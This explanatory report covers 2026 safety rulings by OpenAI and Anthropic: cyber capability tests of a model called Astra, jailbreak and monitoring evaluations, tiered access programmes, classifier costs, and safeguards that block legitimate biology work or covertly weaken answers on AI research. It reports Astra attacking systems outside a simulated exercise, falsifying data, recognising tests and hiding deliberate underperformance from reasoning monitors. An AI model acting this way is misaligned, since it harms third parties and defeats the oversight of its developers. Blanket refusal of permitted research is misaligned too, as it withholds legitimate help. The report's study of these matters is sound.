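Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it. Exploiting a flaw with this information is much easier than finding a new one, and some of the answers may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that.

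OpenAI therefore built its own set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have memorised from public reports. However, each of the 20 flaws counts for five percentage points, so the exact score means little. OpenAI ran this test with the access it planned to give approved defenders, so an ordinary customer would get less help.

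Astra also did better than Sol on several other tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how privately written programs operate without their source code, with four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software resembling OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
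| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, with credit for succeeding at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The most direct evidence came from the expert-led tests, because OpenAI's threshold concerns attacks on real systems without human help. The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Besides breaking into the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system, within 12 hours.

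OpenAI could still have reasonably ruled that the model was below its Critical threshold. One way to meet that threshold is to be able to attack "many" well-protected critical systems, and the experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the security firm that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which makes sense because missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. The Critical ruling also added little delay by then, because OpenAI had already spent August strengthening the safeguards and judged them sufficient on the day of the ruling.

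### How OpenAI judged the safeguards

Under its framework, OpenAI had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered three main disasters that an attacker might cause with Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions of dollars. OpenAI's public summary of its internal Safeguards Report leaves out details that might help attackers and doesn't include an estimate of how likely any of these disasters remained.

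Much of the published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the cybersecurity jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The test was partly designed to make Sol fail, because OpenAI had used AI systems to write the requests and told them to get past its earlier models. Half of the requests came from a system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI tested both models without the classifiers that protect the public versions, so the public versions would be harder to misuse than these figures suggest.

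A comparison with Sol is also a poor guide to whether Astra is safe enough, because Astra can do more damage when its safeguards fail. Astra's safeguards failed about a fifth as often as Sol's in the jailbreak test, but Astra solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges. If potential harm rose in proportion to the number of challenges solved, the overall risk would fall by only about half. Real harm won't scale this exactly, but a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same.

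OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for serious jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to give forbidden help and left it able to do the work well. None of the four found one. OpenAI's own automated search found new techniques that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. The outside testers' failure is therefore encouraging but doesn't show that Astra was secure.

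OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might cause harm without a malicious user. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including attacks on the developers of unrelated software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still took malicious actions outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. The institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

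Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. However, models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

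A model that recognises a test can also look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, about half of its samples across Apollo's exercises included a mention of being tested. Apollo had only three days to run the tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

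OpenAI tried to get around this problem by replaying 54,218 real programming tasks from its own staff. It found 34 cases of seriously unwanted behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This is better evidence than an artificial exercise, though it can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

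OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose and hide the fact, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI wrote in the system card that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

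Deliberate underperformance by a model would cast more doubt on low scores than on high ones. A model can't fake a working break-in, so OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity would stand even if Astra had held back on other tests. But OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra had not reached Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement, and a model could in principle score low because it wasn't trying. Those conclusions are probably right, since OpenAI reported deliberate underperformance only when researchers asked for it, but monitoring gives less assurance of this than it did for Sol.

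OpenAI decided that Astra's better behaviour in tests outweighed the loss of visibility, and it extended its internal monitoring to most of Astra's public use with tools. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model behaves well, but gave no figure for the limit. The published evidence makes a good case that Astra was harder to misuse and better behaved than its predecessor, but it doesn't show what level of risk OpenAI would have considered too high.

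### Anthropic's ruling on automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can depend on a forecast as well as on test results. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. The company acknowledged that AI wrote most of the code it put into use and made its research significantly faster, but did not think AI had doubled the pace of that research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its best tests had saturated and were no longer much help. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger found "noticeably less conviction" behind the low rating.

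The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates.

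In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold. Anthropic would probably have had to treat that threshold as crossed in August if it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard that it used for biological weapons with Mythos 5.

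METR published its own estimate alongside this review on 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The threshold of two is well inside that range, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether Anthropic had crossed it.

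According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR may therefore have had stronger reasons for its conclusion than it could publish, and readers can't check much of its reasoning.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also worked out what doubling the pace would imply. In Anthropic's example, the gain in a year would rise from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, the methods would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years' progress in one.

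Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, if labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that rate would take nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she put the figure at four to nine times, and perhaps ten after including the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with a doubling. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions.

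In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". OpenAI's ruling on Astra, by contrast, relied on attacks the model had carried out.

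A forecast can give a company time to prepare before a danger arrives, but outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a test result. Still, waiting for clear measurements might mean waiting too long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

There is no public sign that the ruling led to any model being delayed or withdrawn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month and was still selling it on 1 December. Releases had also continued through the autumn as estimates of the speed-up rose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model, and about 1.9 once unreleased models were included.

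Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold doesn't automatically block a sale. Blocking sales would do little about the danger of faster AI research, because Anthropic speeds up its research by using its models internally and could keep doing so even if it stopped selling them.

### Whether developers should judge their own models

In both cases, the developer chose the tests, ran most of them and judged the results, and it stood to earn money from a favourable judgment. Critics object that developers are marking their own work, and METR's reviews of Anthropic support that objection. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence because of its sample size and question framing. The public version of the August report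 then stated a firmer conclusion than the private version justified.

Developers can reply that nobody else has the necessary access and expertise. Thorough testing requires versions of a model that rarely refuse, its full written reasoning, and weeks of work by people who know the system. Outsiders often get much less. Apollo couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to use an older model as the comparison when measuring how often Astra mentioned being tested. The UK institute couldn't finish its tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

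Developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor and could hide deliberate underperformance. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he welcomed Anthropic's disclosure of alarming facts it could have kept to itself, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

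Access and expertise are good reasons for developers to run the tests, but not for them to have the final say on what the results mean. To find and report that Anthropic's public wording was too confident, METR needed the private report and permission to publish its findings, but it didn't need to have built the models. Openness about bad results is also valuable, but a company that chooses what to disclose can't prove that it has disclosed everything important.

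Outside review is also limited while the developer sets the terms. Anthropic could veto publication of a METR review of another part of the August report, or remove any passage from it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they worked only from Anthropic's report. The reviewers expected different terms in future. Timing is also a problem, because METR's criticism of the research section appeared 12 weeks after the report, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

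## How one model is released with different levels of access

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. Developers now often handle a dangerous model this way, deciding who may use it, for which subjects, with which safeguards, and whether the company may record what customers send. Anthropic worked out most of these choices on its Mythos models between April and November 2026.

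### From Mythos Preview to verification programmes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Glasswing began with 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. Nobody else could use the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

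When Fable 5 went on sale in June, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Glasswing participants could switch to Mythos 5, for which Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. The company also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A security firm could then study software attacks and a laboratory could study viruses, but neither would automatically be able to do both.

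At first Anthropic added partners from time to time, in consultation with the US government. It later began accepting applications for access. Its Cyber Verification Program began in April by relaxing safeguards on less capable Claude models for approved security workers. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to add Mythos-class models to the programme. A second scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, covers biological research and drug development. Working with the US government, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by August. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through both programmes when it came out in November.

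### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a subscriber using Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's app asks a toxicology question. Classifiers check the message and everything else given to the model, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the subscriber never typed can trigger a block. If the biology classifier flags the request, the app reruns it on Claude Opus 5, notifies the subscriber and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it.

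The conversation then stays on Opus until the subscriber switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Subscribers can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

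The fallback model depends on the subject of the request. Flagged requests about developing advanced AI also go to Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model, since rivals could use that reasoning for distillation. Opus has safeguards too, so it may also refuse a request that Fable declined.

Programmers who set up fallback over the API can accept Anthropic's recommended model for each subject or name up to three of their own. After a fallback, the system sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. This saves the customer from paying for repeated refusals, but one false alarm can move a long piece of work to a weaker model.

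The customer pays the fallback model's price for the fallback answer and may also pay for Fable's refusal. If Fable has already begun to answer, the customer pays Fable's rates for the input and the text it has produced. If the block comes before any output, a cybersecurity refusal is free, but a refusal in biology, AI development or reasoning extraction is charged like any other request. A biology request with 100,000 tokens of new input that is blocked before any output would therefore cost 80 cents on Fable 5.2, plus the price of the answer from Opus.

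Anthropic charged less for blocked requests at launch. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told customers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that blocks before any output were free, and Anthropic charged only the cached-input rate for Opus to reread the conversation. Anthropic still compensates most customers for the cost of moving the stored text to another model. It began charging for some refusals, in subjects where it had measured few false alarms, so that large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards would be more expensive.

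That choice means some biologists are refused help with legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false alarm as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes professional research that could also help someone make a weapon. When a vaccine researcher asks a legitimate question about growing a virus and gets a refusal, the classifier has worked as designed, so the refusal doesn't count as a false alarm.

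### How often the safeguards block harmless work

If attacks are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks will be harmless. For example, if one request in 10,000 is an attack, a classifier that catches every attack but also blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about 100 harmless requests for each attack.

Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak often gets an attacker only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin the attacker reaches only material that was never very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It blocked almost everything in biology. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months,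 so biologists lost access so that users such as programmers and accountants could have the model sooner. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but a virologist could have seen one in nearly every session.

The company has since reported two large improvements. In August, it rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% as a fall in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower description fits the change better, because most professional research remained blocked. The change should have helped someone asking about a blood test much more than someone designing a drug.

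Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the expected reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for flaws in software, but not write code to exploit them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at telling attackers from defenders. The earlier intervention rate was also partly due to a classifier Anthropic added when it restored Fable 5 in July after the June suspension. That classifier blocked one reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

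Customers can't work out from either percentage how many harmless requests Fable still blocks, because Anthropic didn't publish the counts behind them. Anthropic's benchmark results show roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so most of the gap probably comes from tasks that the safeguards interrupted or passed to Opus. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic reported a much smaller gap for the 5.2 models, 75.3% against 74.6%.

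Fallback also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable with Opus's work. Those who used the API without a fallback got refusals instead, so the same model could get different scores depending on how they connected to it.

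### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began verifying security workers before Anthropic announced Glasswing. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its two current tiers, Blue and Red, to 10 August.

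| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cybersecurity models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

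Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red also covers authorised attacks, in which a company pays testers to break into its systems. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and may still be turned down. OpenAI warns companies that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access. Approved users must switch Daybreak on and may not resell it or build it into products for their customers.

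OpenAI had planned to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to Blue users but still hadn't done so after GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November. Blue users who want fewer refusals have to choose a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol. As a result, a self-employed security researcher can't get OpenAI's best model for the work, even after passing every check open to individuals.

OpenAI reaches some smaller organisations through security and consulting firms. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), firms including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare can use the restricted models on behalf of clients, who receive the findings but not access to the models. A hospital with no security staff may well prefer this, though it has to buy the service from one of OpenAI's chosen partners. OpenAI is more selective in biology. Its *Life Science Research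 Special Access Program* admits only certain institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls when deciding which to admit.

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme now has a similar structure, with separate levels for defence and for authorised attacks. Anthropic says customers can't get a third level, Specialized Access, through other companies' products.

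### Data retention as a condition of access

Anthropic required data to be kept for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests, even when customers bought access through another cloud company. It promised to log every time an employee viewed the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

Many businesses had until then used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their text. A law firm or bank that had promised its own clients this arrangement would have had to break the promise or do without Fable 5. Security workers had met the same problem in April, when, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero retention couldn't join the Cyber Verification Program.

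In September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data on cloud systems it controls, Anthropic's software checks the data automatically, and the customer's staff normally do any human review. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention.

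TechSpot called this a shift from Anthropic's earlier position that advanced models required retention. More surprisingly, Anthropic dropped this safeguard for eligible customers before its replacement was ready. One defence is that large, identifiable businesses are unlikely to be attackers themselves, though criminals can steal their accounts, and nobody would then have a record of the earlier requests. Anthropic seems to have become more worried about losing these customers than about missing attacks that stored data would reveal.

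Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which OpenAI's customers have to arrange separately. Anthropic says it continued to require data retention in its Cyber Verification Program, except for organisations already exempt on Fable or Mythos models.

### Who is left out

Restricted access favours organisations that the developer already knows. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit more in the US and abroad. A power company in Portugal runs much of the same software as one in Ohio and faces many of the same attackers, but it had to wait for access. In June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn could give no clear timeline for a broader programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

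Independent researchers have had mixed experiences. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic's software blocked the request as a violation of its usage policy and pointed Helton to the verification form. Another researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. Both cases date from the programme's first weeks and involve weaker models than Mythos, so they show little about how long a small firm would wait for access to the strongest one.

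Anthropic has tried to compensate by funding work that benefits everyone. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for people who repair open-source software, which anyone can use and which often has few paid maintainers. If a Glasswing partner or a credit holder fixes a flaw in a widely used program, the Portuguese power company gets the repair too, but it still can't use the model to examine software that only it runs.

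### The hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers, without telling users, when it detected a request about building advanced AI, such as designing the infrastructure for training a large model. The safeguard could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version of the model, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

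Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that this would widen Anthropic's lead without slowing progress.

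By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to send these requests visibly to Opus. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reposted the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard doesn't give attackers this feedback and can be narrower, with fewer false alarms.

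This is an advantage, but secrecy also caused problems that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure. Any researcher who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether the answer had been weakened deliberately. Outside evaluators would also have tested the weakened answers and underestimated the model's abilities in a field where rapid progress is a danger under Anthropic's own framework.

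The restriction remains, and its purpose is more doubtful than that of the other classifiers. Anthropic now describes it as covering a narrow set of tasks, including designing AI chips and systems that train one model across many machines. Its technical documentation defines the category as help with "the development of competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Slowing the spread of advanced AI may well make the world safer, as Anthropic believes, but it also protects Anthropic's business. The company hasn't offered outside researchers a verification programme like those for security and biology.

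### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic cited safety as the reason for its decision. In the model card, which WaveSpeed quotes, it pointed to the model's "large increase in capabilities". The company planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before offering Mythos-class models widely. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

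Anthropic's next steps fit this explanation, since they were a lot of expensive work if safety was only a pretext. It introduced new cybersecurity safeguards with Opus 4.7 in April. In the month before Fable 5 went on sale, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful requests. They didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

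Axios noted that in less than three months, Anthropic went from treating the model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling a public version, Fable 5. But Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology requests and a wide range of hacking requests, so the public still couldn't buy what Anthropic had withheld in April.

A second theory, for which there is little direct evidence, is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. According to mythos.one, leaked drafts described a model that needed substantially more computing than Opus, and Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5. Anthropic was also short of capacity in June, but it announced that shortage and rationed subscribers' use. It could have done the same in April, or sold the model to whoever would pay most, and a shortage doesn't explain why it chose organisations that defend software.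 The $100 million in credits doesn't settle the question, since it is less than 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue and could have used little computing.

Other observers suspect that Anthropic limited access for publicity. *Behold Mythos!* mentions sceptics who think the company was trying to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. Anthropic did get attention for a product that few people could try, and it confidentially filed to list its shares about a week before it released Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden limits on AI research strengthened the argument that companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. These points bear on Anthropic's credibility in general, but they don't show what the company was thinking in April.

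OpenAI's behaviour counts somewhat against the publicity theory. It criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, then restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, according to a TechCrunch headline that AppSec Santa quotes. As a rival, OpenAI had a strong reason to expose a bluff but restricted access too, though it may have wanted the same prestige.

Safety is the best-supported of the three explanations. The other two may have made the decision easier, because a company gives up less revenue by withholding a model that it could only have served to a few customers. Anthropic hasn't published its capacity and demand forecasts from April, which would show how much revenue it expected to lose.

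## How safety measures affect prices and prices affect risk

Developers may pass the cost of running safeguards on to customers, and cheaper tokens let attackers afford more attempts. Researchers have measured how much computing some safeguards use and how the success rate of simulated attacks rises with spending. They have mostly inferred the effects on list prices and real crime.

### What classifiers cost to run

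The simplest way to monitor a model is to have a second one read everything it receives. This could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). Developers therefore use smaller models as classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, still added 23.7% to computing costs.

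*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the overhead of its classifier system by counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write, then pricing them at Anthropic's API rates. The result is a ratio of list prices, which equals the ratio of real costs only if Anthropic makes the same margin on its small and large models.

Anthropic has since made its classifiers much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began with a change that raised the cost. They used a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, so that it can catch an attacker who tells the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". This took 50% more computing than the first system. They then saved money by running a cheap check on all traffic and the expensive classifier only on suspicious conversations:

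**Average cost of checking = cost of the first check + share of traffic escalated × cost of the second check**

In one version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was about 43% (33% + 10%) of running the second check on everything. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 5.5%, an eighth of the earlier figure.

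The table converts the researchers' relative costs into a share of serving costs, assuming that the first system added 23.7%.

| System | Added to serving cost | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 23.7% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 36% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 6.6% | 9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.8% | 5 |

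Anthropic estimates about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The system also seems harder to defeat than the first, though its vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders make similar requests. Even there, Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors from a probe backed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than from Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But their methods did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts, so strong protection may still be expensive.

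A separate classifier costs the same whichever model it guards, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a small model. Using Haiku 5.5 as the classifier would cost 10 cents per million input tokens at list prices. That would add about 1% to Fable 5.2's input price of $8, but it would double Haiku's own. Probes largely avoid this problem. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, at virtually no extra cost.

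### OpenAI's 20% estimate

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much compute as the inference (running of trained models) being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. The estimate covered internal training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all internal use of Astra with tools before its release.

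OpenAI's monitoring probably costs more than Anthropic's classifiers because it has to follow what a model does over a long task. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes layers that run from probes through a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent and further automated investigation to people. The later layers examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and the full sequence of events, which can take many tokens.

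OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so the 20% can't be applied to its whole computing bill. If it monitored a fifth of its computing, monitoring would add 4% to the total. OpenAI told reporters that this was an internal research cost and that it would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Research costs don't affect the gross margin on a token, though somebody eventually has to pay for them. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to most public use of Astra with tools, which does add to the cost of serving customers. The August estimate was made before this extension and doesn't include it.

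Responding to a safety failure also costs money. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its research may well have cost more.

### Whether customers pay for safeguards

Suppose a seller charges $50 per million output tokens and serving them costs $25, a gross margin of 50%. If safeguards add 20% to the serving cost, it rises to $30 and the margin falls to 40%. To get back to 50%, the seller has to charge $60, which is 20% more. If it only wants to keep its profit of $25 per million tokens, $55 is enough. In general:

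**New margin = 1 − (serving cost ÷ price) × (1 + overhead)**

The effect is much smaller when serving costs are a small part of the price. If they are 15% of the price, as Anthropic's reported 85% margin may imply, the same 20% overhead cuts the margin only from 85% to 82%. A 1% overhead, like that of Anthropic's newer classifiers, would cut a 50% margin to 49.5%.

List prices show no clear sign of safeguard costs. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 as for Mythos 5.2, although Fable has more safeguards, and OpenAI charges extra for some restricted models that refuse less. Falling serving costs can also hide the expense, since a 17% fall cancels a 20% overhead. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that OpenAI's computing margin was improving. Developers may well absorb safeguard costs and charge what the market will bear, but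 we can't confirm this from their price lists.

Sales lost to false alarms may now cost developers more than running the classifiers. For a seller with a 50% margin, a classifier that raises costs by 1% reduces profit by half a cent per dollar of revenue. Losing 1% of sales to customers annoyed by false alarms reduces profit by the same amount. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to spend more on a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests.

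### What a successful attack costs

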